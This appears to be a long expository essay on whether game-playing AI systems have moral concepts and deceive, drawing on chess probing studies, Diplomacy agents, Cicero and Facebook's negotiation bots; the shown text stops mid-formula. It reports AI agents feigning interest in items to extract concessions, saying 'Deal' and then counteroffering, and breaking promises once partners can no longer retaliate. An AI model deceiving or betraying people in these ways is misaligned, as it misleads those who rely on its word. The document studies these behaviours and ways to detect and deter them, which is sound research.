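A concept must also apply to new cases. Unseen positions are a fair test of a chess concept, but a moral concept must apply across situations that look nothing alike. A person who understands harm, for example, recognises it in both a theft and a careless repair. A program that avoids one sort of event because its designers penalised that event has not shown that it can recognise harm in such different cases.

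A network that passed the tests of decoding, use and transfer for a concept like harm would have a moral concept, even if it used that concept to deceive others, as a swindler uses his understanding of honesty.

### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero and Leela

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched the chess network for concepts that human players use. They took some concepts from the program Stockfish 8, including threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and wrote 116 more. They trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer of the network and at many points during a million steps of training. AlphaZero had learned entirely from self-play, so they used the human games only to test it.

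McGrath and colleagues scored most of the probes by r², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall judgement of a position, the score was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and exceeded 0.75 after the tenth layer by 64,000 steps. They also fitted a formula that predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from the human concepts. Material (the pieces each side has left) began to matter in this formula at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility began to matter at about 32,000. Standard openings emerged between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

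Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. Before seeing the measurements, he described much the same order. The version from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of what the pieces were worth, the version from 32,000 had a solid one, and the version from 64,000 was better at judging whether a king was safe.

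These results are strong evidence that concepts can be decoded from the systems, but weaker evidence that the systems use them. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and that a probe may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether a network uses the information in its activations. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that builds on AlphaZero, and switched off its search so that its policy network chose moves alone. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, perhaps with one piece added or removed, that greatly changed which move the network preferred. They then ran the network on the original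 board but replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. If the output changed a lot, the network needed the information stored at that square.

The important squares included the one where the player's second move would land, although the network only had to choose the first move. Replacing that square's activations in layer 10 lowered the odds of the correct move enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Leaving out the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential of the other squares had an average effect that would take 50% down to only about 37%. A probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network. Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that the network solved, so they showed that it can compute ahead, but not that it does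 so in every position.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varies greatly with the position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network into simpler components and matched many of them to chess ideas. One component responds to the opponent's knights, with no errors in the sample they checked. Another responds to squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate, and was right 67% of the time.

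Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of evidence outside chess. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's design did not include an explicit model of the game. They decoded the directions in which it would later push the boxes and watched these plans change as it processed a level. When they altered a plan inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

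A network can also compute an answer and then fail to act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer of Leela's network would choose if it were the last. In 8,648 hard puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. In 97.0% of these, the network's own value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. The late layers favoured cautious play, and when the researchers steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They call the preference a "safety prior", but they mean safety in chess, such as protecting the king, rather than the safety of people.

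None of these studies looked for a moral concept, and a probe can find only the concepts its designers test for. Networks can hold concepts that people have not named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search of AlphaZero for concepts absent from human games. The researchers checked that another AI could learn each concept, then gave four top grandmasters puzzles that illustrated them. These concepts were also about how to play chess well.

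### Why Go gives a network no use for a concept of harm

The argument that these programs lack moral concepts rests on how they learn, because none of the studies above looked for such concepts. AlphaZero's network is trained to predict which moves its search will favour and who will win. Training does not select for features that help with neither prediction.

Within a game of Go, harming the opponent means reducing their chance of winning. Go is zero-sum, so if AlphaZero's network estimates its own result as v, its estimate of the opponent's result is −v, and a separate measure of harm to the opponent would be redundant. Harm outside the game, such as humiliating a beginner, is not represented on the board. If AlphaZero reached the same position against a nervous child and against a copy of itself, its network would receive the same input and produce the same output.

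Nobody can run the transfer test either. AlphaZero's chess network takes in an 8 × 8 × 119 block of numbers that encodes recent positions and a few other facts, such as whether a player may still castle, so there is no way to show it a broken promise and a stolen wallet and see whether it treats them alike.

This is inferred from the training set-up, not from probing the network. A network may contain patterns left over from training that correlate with something moral, but like the jet streams in the climate model, they would not be concepts the system uses unless changing them changed its moves. Chess vocabulary can also mislead. Researchers can decode what players call threats and sacrifices, but a threat is often just a capture a player could make next, and a sacrifice is a piece given up for an advantage.

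The same reasoning applies to two-player poker, where one player wins what the other loses. It is weaker when a program's reward depends on how others fare, or when others can punish it, because representing harm or fairness might then improve the program's results.

### Agents that lose reward for breaking norms

Designers can set a program's rewards so that it scores higher by following a norm. In a car-racing game, for example, they can subtract reward whenever the program causes a collision. The program will tend to learn to avoid collisions if the penalty is larger than what it gains by ramming other cars.

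A small calculation shows how such a penalty works. Take the prisoner's dilemma again, with 3 points each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Suppose the designers subtract p points from a program's reward whenever it defects against a cooperator. If the other player cooperates with probability q, the program's average rewards are:

- 3q for cooperating
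- (5 − p)q + (1 − q) for defecting

Cooperating is better when q(p − 1) is greater than 1, where p is the penalty and q is the probability that the other player cooperates. The penalty must be above 2 against a player who always cooperates and above 3 against one who cooperates half the time. Against one who always defects, no penalty of this kind makes cooperating better. Raising p from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the best reply to a player who always cooperates from defecting to cooperating, so a program can switch to cooperating without having learned anything about betrayal.

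Punishment can also come from other agents. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train agents to forage for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison takes effect only later, so an agent has trouble learning which berry made it ill. When eating the poisonous berries was taboo and other agents punished it, the taboo helped agents overcome this difficulty, and they did better.

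Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. With this "silly rule", the agents learned to punish violations and obey taboos faster and more stably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. A plausible reason is that a second taboo gave them more violations to practise on. The benefit came from learning to punish and comply, which an agent can learn without distinguishing a rule that prevents harm from one that doesn't.

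In a third kind of design, an agent's reward depends on how its partner is doing. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, placed a tall agent and a short agent on a map with red and yellow fruit. The tall agent could pick from trees and shrubs and eat any fruit, but could not tell the colours apart. The short agent could eat only yellow fruit and pick only from shrubs, where it succeeded in 30% of its attempts. It could signal which fruit it needed by trying to pick it, and the tall agent could then pick that fruit and drop it for the short one. On some maps, a desert separated the yellow fruit from the red, and helping took more effort when the desert was wider.

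The tall agent's reward at each step was:

r′ = r_tall − β · max(r̃_tall − r̃_short, 0)

Here r_tall is the reward from fruit the tall agent has just eaten, and r̃ is each agent's running total, which shrinks by 2.5% at every step. If the tall agent's total is 4 and the short agent's is 1, a tall agent with β = 0.75 loses 2.25 points at that step. It loses no points when the short agent is ahead.

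Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The desert's width ranged from 0 to 15 in training and from 0 to 20 in testing. As the desert widened, the agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with β = 0.5. The agent with β = 0.25 did not help once the cost increased.

### A moral concept, a habit or a price

Mao and colleagues used an idea from animal psychology to propose a way to tell moral motives from other ones. An animal acting for a reward stops when the reward loses its value, but an animal acting out of habit continues. They reasoned that an agent that helps for moral reasons should keep helping even as it has to give up more to do so. In tasks unrelated to morality, it should still respond to how much it has to give up, because otherwise it may just be inflexible.

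The researchers drew no conclusion about their agents' moral cognition because they had not yet run the comparison with a morally neutral task. They thought the tall agents would probably still carry fruit across the desert if the short agent were missing, which would mean the behavior was a habit.

The results also fit the idea that the agents were responding to a penalty. Their helpfulness rose with β, which the designers chose. The formula penalizes the tall agent for being ahead, and the agent could narrow the gap either by helping the short agent or by eating less itself. A person who cared about the short agent would see a large difference between these options, because only the first feeds it.

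During training, an agent adjusts its behaviour to a penalty. Once training ends, the network's settings stop changing, so the agent may keep avoiding the penalised action out of habit even if the penalty has gone. An observer who saw only this might mistake the habit for a principle. To find evidence of a moral concept, researchers would need cases that the designers' rewards and penalties did not cover. Suppose a racing program had lost reward only for collisions. If it also refused to force rivals off the track without touching them, even when refusing put it at a disadvantage, it would have generalised in the right direction.

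*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* offers another standard, that people may follow a norm from fear of punishment but sincerely endorse it only if they find compliance rewarding in itself. This standard is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because designers can make anything rewarding in itself by adding a term to the reward. The tall agents come close to meeting it, even though their formula contains only a difference between two totals. The same paper reports a view that people follow social norms only if others who matter to them also do so or approve, whereas many regard moral norms as unconditional. The taboo on the harmless berry is conditional in this sense, since an agent had no reason to obey it except that others would punish a violation.

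Simple learning alone is not a good reason to deny that these agents have moral concepts. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement of norms may be very simple too. On this account, familiar behaviour makes people feel good, and unfamiliar behaviour makes them uncomfortable and less friendly. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* asks how far such an account should extend. Female fruit flies copy one another's preferences for males of a particular colour, and these preferences spread as local traditions. If conformity is enough for norms, the flies have them. A stricter account might also require enforcement, or commentary that calls behaviour inappropriate and not merely unwelcome.

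Köster and colleagues' agents obey taboos and enforce them, so they would count as following norms on all but the strictest of these accounts. But a norm can be about anything, including whether to eat a harmless berry, and none of these experiments showed an agent applying an idea of harm or fairness to a new case.

### Whether social play could breed morality

Dealing with other agents might teach an AI morality without designers having to specify moral rewards. An AI that gained by treating others well and lost by betraying them might come to value kindness for its own sake. Supporters of this view can point to human evolution. Sociopaths have not taken over the population, and people are fairly good at telling when someone who wants a deal doesn't care about them. If real care that others can verify reliably wins trust, training might produce it in machines too.

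Nate Soares of MIRI objects that kindness is only one way to gain the benefits of trust. An agent could instead keep a long record of honesty, or make its thinking easy for others to inspect. He also argues that many details of human kindness, such as how far people adopt one another's aims and how long their patience lasts, could have been different, because they depended on our ancestors' circumstances and on how human brains work. A very different mind in which these details were different would probably not have anything that people would recognise as kindness.

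He uses empathy as an example. People may understand others with the same mental machinery that they use to understand themselves, which would make it easy for the thought of someone else's pain to become painful. An AI might have no such overlap. Self-play programs do have some, because they evaluate both sides with the same network. AlphaZero turns the board round and runs the same calculation for the opponent, but it then counts the opponent's good prospects as bad for itself. Shared machinery is evidently not enough to produce empathy when one player's loss is the other's gain.

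Soares also doubts that kindness would survive an AI's examination of its own aims. For example, an AI might be kind only to people it can see. A person who noticed this inconsistency in themselves might extend the kindness to strangers far away, whereas the AI might drop the kindness. Soares admits that his specific examples are implausible but uses them to illustrate his general point that small differences in how a mind resolves such conflicts can greatly change what it does.

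His objection is an argument, not an experimental result. The berry experiment gives it some support, since the agents gained the benefits of a useful taboo through punishment, without needing to care about one another. But the experiment is weak evidence against the hopeful view, because the foraging game probably gave agents little reason to tell sincere partners from insincere ones, and that ability is supposed to make real care advantageous.

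The two sides disagree about whether training would produce real care more easily than a convincing imitation, and whether that care would last once an agent no longer needed anyone's trust. To test the second question on a small scale, researchers could train agents among partners who can retaliate, then pair them with one who cannot. They could then check whether the agents still avoid harming that partner in ways that never came up in training.

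## Bluffing, feinting, lying and breaking promises

An agent that no longer needs a partner's trust can mislead that partner with or without words. Poker players mislead one another through their bets, and StarCraft players do so through their troop movements. In games with conversation, such as Diplomacy, players can also lie and break promises. Whether a program has done any of these things depends partly on how they are defined, because some definitions require beliefs and intentions that a program may not have.

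### Telling the acts apart

A bluff is an action that suggests something false about a player's position, such as a large bet on a worthless hand. A feint suggests something false about what the player will do next, as when a general marches a few troops north so that the enemy leaves the south undefended. Withholding information takes even less effort, since the player only has to keep quiet about something the other player would want to know.

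The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which is making a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The statement may turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the man is with his cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner lied without deceiving the interrogators about where the man was.

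A true statement can also deceive. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts misleading truths like this as deception but not as lies. It treats actions that give a false impression, and silence that leads someone to a false conclusion, the same way.

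Promises are harder to classify because their honesty depends on what the speaker was planning. Suppose that in a game of Diplomacy, England promises to help Germany's fleet into Sweden and then does something else. If England had already decided not to help, the promise was a lie about its plans. If England meant to help but changed its mind when France attacked, the promise was sincere and England later broke it. The words, moves and damage to Germany could be identical in both cases, so Germany could tell them apart only by finding out what England had planned when it made the promise.

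*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counts broken commitments in the game Diplomacy. A player breaks a commitment by agreeing to make a move and then not ordering it. Anyone with the messages and the orders can check this. But the count includes honest mistakes, such as mistyped orders, and a player who claims to have mistyped an order may be lying.

### Does deception need an intention?

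Traditionally, deceiving somebody means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. In a 1977 paper on the intent to deceive, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defined deception more broadly and lying more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that one person deceives another by causing or allowing them to gain a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true belief or miss out on a true one. None of these strictly requires an intention, so on their account somebody who mistakenly tells a colleague that there is no talk on Friday has deceived the colleague. Many philosophers object that this person has only misled the colleague. Others add that keeping somebody ignorant is different from deceiving them, because an ignorant person need not believe anything false.

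For Chisholm and Feehan, to lie is to assert something you do not believe, and a statement counts as an assertion only if the speaker thinks the listener is justified in taking it as sincere. The liar invites the listener's trust and betrays it. A robbery victim who falsely says "I have no money" is therefore not lying if he thinks the thief has no good reason to expect the truth. The same might be true of false statements in games where players have little reason to expect the truth.

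It is hard to say whether a game-playing program has beliefs or intentions in the sense these definitions require. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, therefore define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They ask whether a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. In an appendix they argue that some AI systems may well have beliefs and goals, but their definition does not depend on this. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), similarly defines deception as inducing false beliefs to gain a benefit, drawing on research into how animals signal to one another.

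Leaving beliefs out of the definition of deception makes it easier to apply but also brings in some doubtful cases. Park and colleagues count a language model as deceptive when it repeats a common misconception, because it was trained to predict text rather than to state truths. They acknowledge that some people will disagree. Repeating a popular error about knuckle-cracking is very different from hiding an attack in a game, and the two would probably need different remedies.

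*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) takes a more formal approach, with a check that a computer can run. The check considers a speaker S, a target T and a claim φ, using a mathematical model of the game they are playing. It reports that S deceives T if, in any possible setting of the game, all of these conditions hold:

- S intends to influence T's decision.
- T believes φ.
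- S does not believe φ.
- φ is false.

The check works out what S intends by comparing S's behaviour with an alternative, called a reference policy. The intention in the first condition concerns what T does, so S can satisfy the condition without aiming to produce a false belief, which the traditional definition requires.

### Pluribus's bluffs and AlphaStar's feints

Park and colleagues cite the video of Pluribus's very large bluff as an example of AI deception. One hand is weak evidence of a systematic pattern, but Pluribus's method does produce bluffs regularly.

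When a poker program bluffs at the best frequency, it is less clear whether its bluffs produce false beliefs. In a simplified game with a 1-chip pot and a 1-chip bet, where the bettor has the best hand half the time, the best strategy makes one bet in three a bluff. An opponent who knows this should raise their estimate of the probability that the bettor has the best hand from 1/2 to 2/3 after seeing a bet. If the bet is a bluff, the new estimate is further from the truth. But it is accurate over many hands, because two bets in three do come from the best hand, and the opponent may fold without ever believing that the bettor is strong. Opponents who don't know how often the program bluffs are more likely to form false beliefs.

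The traditional definition also requires an intention to produce a false belief. Pluribus chooses its bets by how many chips they are expected to win, which depends partly on the chance that others will fold. It wins the same number of chips whether they fold because of a mistaken belief or out of caution.

For AlphaStar, Park and colleagues rely on a 2019 news article, which describes the program sending forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. The opponent has to guess the plan from the movements. But AlphaStar could also have sent the troops to attack and changed its plan once it saw the defences. An abandoned attack differs from a feint in the same way that a sincere promise later broken differs from an insincere one. Bush and colleagues' experiment decoding a Sokoban agent's plans suggests a way to tell the two apart. Researchers could look for a different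 target in AlphaStar's activations when the troops set out, then alter those activations to see whether the movement changed. Park and colleagues do not report such a test.

The definitions give different verdicts on these cases:

| Definition | Pluribus's bluff | AlphaStar's feint |
|---|---|---|
| Lying, according to Chisholm and Feehan | No, because the program states nothing | No, because the program states nothing |
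| Deception, traditional definition | Probably not, because the program optimizes for chips and not for beliefs | Unclear without evidence of a plan to mislead |
| Deception, according to Chisholm and Feehan | Yes, if an opponent forms a false belief | Yes, if an opponent forms a false belief |
| Deception, according to Park and colleagues | Yes, though a well-informed opponent may not be systematically misled | Yes, if the program does it regularly |
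| The formal check | Yes, in hands where an opponent believes the program is strong | Depends on whether the program had a different plan |

The formal check is easier to apply to a bluff than to a feint, because the fact hidden in a bluff is the program's cards, which are part of its input. A feint hides a plan, and a program that chooses one action at a time may not have one.

### Is deception wrong when the rules allow it?

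Most people don't think a poker player does anything wrong by bluffing, and the usual explanation is that the players have consented to it. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that a lie, by definition, violates the listener's right to judge freely, so nobody can lie to a person who has given up that right by agreeing to hear untruths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that tacit consent could be enough.

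In 1968 Albert Carr extended this reasoning to business in a *Harvard Business Review* article on whether bluffing is ethical. He compared business to poker and argued that people should judge a business bluff by the rules of business, not by the standards of private life. The philosopher Thomas Carson gives some support to part of this view. He describes two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, each knowing that the other does the same. If one says "That is the highest I can go", Carson does not count it as a lie, because neither negotiator is guaranteeing that such statements are true.

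The comparison with poker is weaker when only one side knows the rules. Poker players choose to play and can leave, whereas somebody buying their first house may not know that the seller's agent regards the conversation as a game. Consent from the agent's usual rivals doesn't cover the buyer. Critics of Grotius's approach also complain that it lets people escape blame by redefining "lie". A deceptive statement may be wrong even if it is not technically a lie.

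The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *What is Lying?* (2009) that a lie is saying what you believe to be false when you believe that a norm against doing so is in effect, though he later revised this definition to deal with counterexamples such as irony. The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, but they probably don't suspend that norm. If players expected no truth at all, they would ignore one another's messages, and nobody could form an alliance or gain anything by betraying one. They probably still expect a good deal of honesty and have agreed to risk being deceived. If so, a false promise in Diplomacy can be a lie without wronging the person who hears it.

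This consent does not cover everything that happens during the game. A player who invents a family emergency to win sympathy gives the others a false belief about that player's real life, which may outlast the game. Players may also be wrong about who they are playing against, as happened in an early negotiation experiment.

### Feigned interest in *Deal or No Deal?*

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs at Facebook to bargain in English over a small collection of books, hats and balls. Each side had its own values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and could not see the other's. Every item was worth something to at least one side, and some to both. If the two sides failed to agree, both scored 0.

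The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and trained a neural network to predict the words of these conversations. Unlike a modern language model, it was trained on almost nothing but people haggling over books, hats and balls. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily.

The researchers tried two ways of making it bargain better. One was reinforcement learning, in which the network negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitation-trained version. Its reward was its score minus its running average, so with an average of 6, a score of 8 counted as +2 and a score of 3 as −3. They kept the partner fixed because training both sides together made both drift away from human language. For the same reason, they trained the network on the human dialogues again after every four reinforcement learning updates.

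In the other method, the program generated 10 possible messages at each turn, simulated the rest of the conversation 5 times for each, and sent the one with the highest average score. It could simulate its partner's replies because the network had learned to predict both sides of a conversation.

When it used both methods against the imitation-trained network, the program scored 8.3 points on average and its opponent 4.2. The results against people were quite different. This table gives average scores with failed negotiations counted as 0:

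| Program | Program's score | Human's score | Negotiations that reached a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With simulated conversations | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The program with both methods outscored its human partners, but it earned no more than the program that only imitated people. It scored much higher in the deals it made, with 8.0 points against the imitation program's 6.2, but it lost this advantage because so many people walked away. According to Lewis and colleagues, people often preferred getting nothing to giving in to an opponent who would not compromise. The program had practised against a simulated partner that lacked this tendency and so rarely punished stubbornness.

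Lewis and colleagues also found many cases where the program showed interest in an item worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as if it were a concession. In their example, two hats were worth 5 points each to the program and everything else was worth 0. The program first asked for everything except the ball. The human refused, saying that the ball would give them nothing, although it was worth 2 points to them. The program then said it needed the hats and the human could have the rest. The human accepted and scored 6, while the program scored 10. If the human had known that only the hats were worth anything to the program, they might have held out for one of them, which would have given the human 8 points and the program 5.

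The researchers concluded that their agents had "*learnt to deceive* without any explicit human design". Park and colleagues cite the study as a case of a program misrepresenting its preferences. In the example, though, the program did not lie. Its opening message was an offer, not a claim about what it wanted, and its later statement that it needed the hats was true. The offer misled through what it implied, much like Mary's answer about Valentino.

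It is also uncertain whether the program asked for the worthless books as a bargaining tactic. It might have asked for them only because people in the training conversations often asked for several items at once and doing so did not lower its score. Lewis and colleagues do not report how often the program did this compared with the one trained only to imitate. If the requests became much more common when the program optimized for points, that would be good evidence that it learned the tactic because it worked. Even then, the program's simulations predicted what the partner would say and what score would follow, which did not require representing what the partner believed.

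The program also sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated the people it was talking to. The researchers suggest that these words usually came near the end of the human conversations, when partners rarely kept bargaining, so in the program's simulations they seemed to make an offer more likely to succeed. If so, the program used words of commitment because of how people tend to respond to them, without treating them as a commitment.

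Lewis and colleagues told the human partners they were negotiating with other people, and few of the partners seemed to realise otherwise. People who agree to bargain can expect a rival to hide its preferences, but that agreement isn't consent to a false statement from the researchers about the experiment itself.

### Contracts and betrayal in Diplomacy

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied broken promises between programs that did not use human language. The programs played Diplomacy, in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete to control the majority of certain provinces called supply centres. Players negotiate before each round of moves, then all move at the same time. They gain by coordinating, because one player's unit can support another's, but the rules don't force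 them to keep their agreements.

The researchers started with a program that had learned to play without communication, first by imitating human moves and then by reinforcement learning. They added contracts, which restrict what two players may do on the next turn. In one version, two players could agree not to attack each other's provinces. In the other, each player could propose an exact set of moves for both sides, and the contract took effect if both proposed the same set.

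To choose a contract, the program simulated what might happen on the next turn and estimated each side's chance of winning. It then looked for a contract that was good for both, using the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the contract with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose each side has a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises the chances to 20% and 12% gives gains of 10 and 2 percentage points, with a product of 20. One that raises both to 15% gives each side 5 points, with a product of 25. The program would choose the equal contract, although the first has a larger total gain.

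While contracts were binding, programs that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not. With peace contracts, the advantage was up to 56%. The researchers then let some programs break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" agreed to contracts, then ignored them when choosing its moves. A "Conditional Deviator" simulated several possible moves, assuming its partner would keep the agreement, and chose the best one. Even the Simple Deviator significantly outperformed programs that always kept their contracts, and the Conditional Deviator won two or three times as often as they did.

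These agents show why it can be difficult to apply human distinctions to a program. The Simple Deviator broke its commitments without planning to betray anyone, since it just ignored what it had agreed. The Conditional Deviator exploited its partner's reliance on the contract, but it chose its move after agreeing. Because neither agent had a plan when it agreed, it makes little sense to ask whether its promise was sincere. Counting broken commitments still works, because it only requires comparing the agreement with the move.

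### Making it costly to break a promise

Kramár and colleagues next built agents that responded to betrayal. "Binary Negotiators" refused to make any more contracts with a player who had broken one. This significantly reduced the deviators' advantage. "Sanctioning Agents" went further and tried to make the deviator lose. After a betrayal, they chose the moves that maximised

V_i − αV_j,

where V_i is the agent's own chance of winning, V_j is the deviator's, and α is how much weight the agent gives to hurting the deviator. The researchers set α to 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 15%, while another gives them 18% and 5%. The agent would normally choose the first move, but after a betrayal it would choose the second, because 18 − 5 is greater than 20 − 15. It gives up 2 percentage points to take 10 away from the deviator.

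The Conditional Deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents when the latter made up most of the players. But these deviators broke agreements whenever they saw even a slight advantage, which provoked retaliation early in the game. The researchers therefore built a "Learned Deviator" that kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one was above a certain threshold and the other players' remaining ability to retaliate was below another. They tested many pairs of thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games for each pair, with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents.

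With the best thresholds, the Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its exact-move contracts. It broke contracts late, on average at turn 82 in peace-contract games that lasted an average of 101 turns. It won just over half of the games in which it broke a contract. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents with peace contracts, and 1.0% more often with exact-move contracts. The researchers note that human Diplomacy players sometimes also keep their promises until a crucial betrayal near the end.

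An agent that keeps more than 99% of its promises would seem honest to anyone who watched it for a few turns. But it decides whether to keep a promise based only on how much it would gain by breaking it and the risk of retaliation, and doesn't treat the promise itself as a reason to do anything. It stops keeping its promises when the other players have become too weak to punish it, while a person who kept promises because they valued honesty would not stop for that reason.

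*AI Deception* claims that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when outside conditions trigger it. The Diplomacy results support the importance of incentives, but they show that other players can change those incentives enough to make deception rare.

Kramár and colleagues built the inclination to punish into the agents, which did not learn it themselves. Punishing a deviator hurts the punisher's own results, so agents that could keep learning might stop doing it. They describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only close to an equilibrium, because the Learned Deviator still gains slightly by betraying them. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might make cooperation more stable.

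Designers can also prevent deception without changing the game's rewards. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* tested a method called shielding, which replaces a deceptive strategy with a safe one, in two small games. In the first, an agent trained without a safeguard learned to deceive, because that was the optimal strategy. With shielding, the agent learned the best honest strategy in both games. A method that removed the agent's incentive to influence its target also worked in the first game. In the second game, that method left the agent with no useful strategy, because influencing the target was the only way to score. Shielding requires designers to recognise deception, but the agent does not need to.

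Sanctions likewise depend on noticing broken promises. This was easy with Kramár and colleagues' contracts because a program could compare the agreed moves with the actual ones, but it is much harder when players negotiate in English. Wongkamjan and colleagues used thousands of human-annotated messages to train a program to work out which moves a Diplomacy message commits a player to. The program scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the human annotations. Agents that relied on it to decide whom to punish would miss some betrayals and retaliate against some partners who had kept their word.

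## How Cicero was designed to be honest

Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy against people and negotiates with them in English. Its developers tried to make its messages match its moves. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they had kept Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" in a game where dishonesty is common. *AI Deception* later reported that Cicero broke deals and told outright falsehoods. The two accounts differ largely because the honesty measures controlled only some of Cicero's behavior.

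### The rules of Diplomacy

Each of Diplomacy's seven players controls one European power on the eve of the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. The more centres a player holds, the more armies and fleets they can keep.

On each turn, a player gives every unit one order. A unit can stay in place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea. All units are equally strong and there are no dice. If two units try to enter the same region, the one with more support gets in, and if the support is equal, neither does. A player acting alone therefore makes little progress against a competent neighbour.

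The players negotiate privately, in pairs. They all submit their orders at once, so a player finds out that an ally has attacked only when it is too late to respond that turn.

Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe the scoring in Cicero's games. A player who gains 18 centres wins outright and scores 1, and the others score 0. If nobody has won by the end of the game's eighth year, the players share the point in proportion to the squares of their centre counts. For example, if they finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares add up to 238 and the leader scores 100/238, or about 0.42. The seven scores always add up to 1, so the average is 1/7, or about 0.143. Cicero measures the value of a move as the final score it can expect.

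### The language model

Cicero combines a language model, which writes its messages, with a planner, which chooses its moves. The language model has 2.7 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. It first learned from internet text by restoring damaged passages, a task similar to predicting the next word.

The team then trained it on games from webDiplomacy.net. They had records of 125,261 games, 40,408 of which included conversation, for a total of about 12.9 million messages. For each message, the model received the conversation so far, the position on the board, the recent orders and a rating of the sender's skill from 1 to 5, and it learned to predict what the sender wrote. When Cicero played, the team set the rating to 5 so that the model would imitate the better players.

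Unlike AlphaZero and Pluribus, Cicero learned from people bargaining, reassuring and accusing one another. But the team used reinforcement learning only for its planner, not its language model. This removed one way that the program could have picked up misleading phrases because they worked. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues had rewarded a network for the points its conversations earned, and it began to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to it.

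### The planner and its pull towards human play

The planner predicts what the other six players will do, then picks Cicero's orders. It relies on a value function that estimates every player's final score from the position on the board. The team trained this function by self-play but could not use self-play alone. An earlier algorithm had reached superhuman strength in a two-player, conversation-free version of Diplomacy, then did poorly in games with several people because it did not play the way human allies expected.

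Their solution was a method called piKL. It starts from an anchor policy, written τ, which comes from a model trained to imitate human players. Given the position and the conversation, τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose the set of orders a. piKL then assumes that each player chooses probabilities π that maximise

U = u − λ · D(π‖τ),

where u is the player's expected final score. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the "KL" in the name. It is the sum of π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)) over all the possible sets of orders, and it is zero when π and τ are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets how much a departure from human habits costs. If the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the best choice is to make π(a) proportional to

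τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

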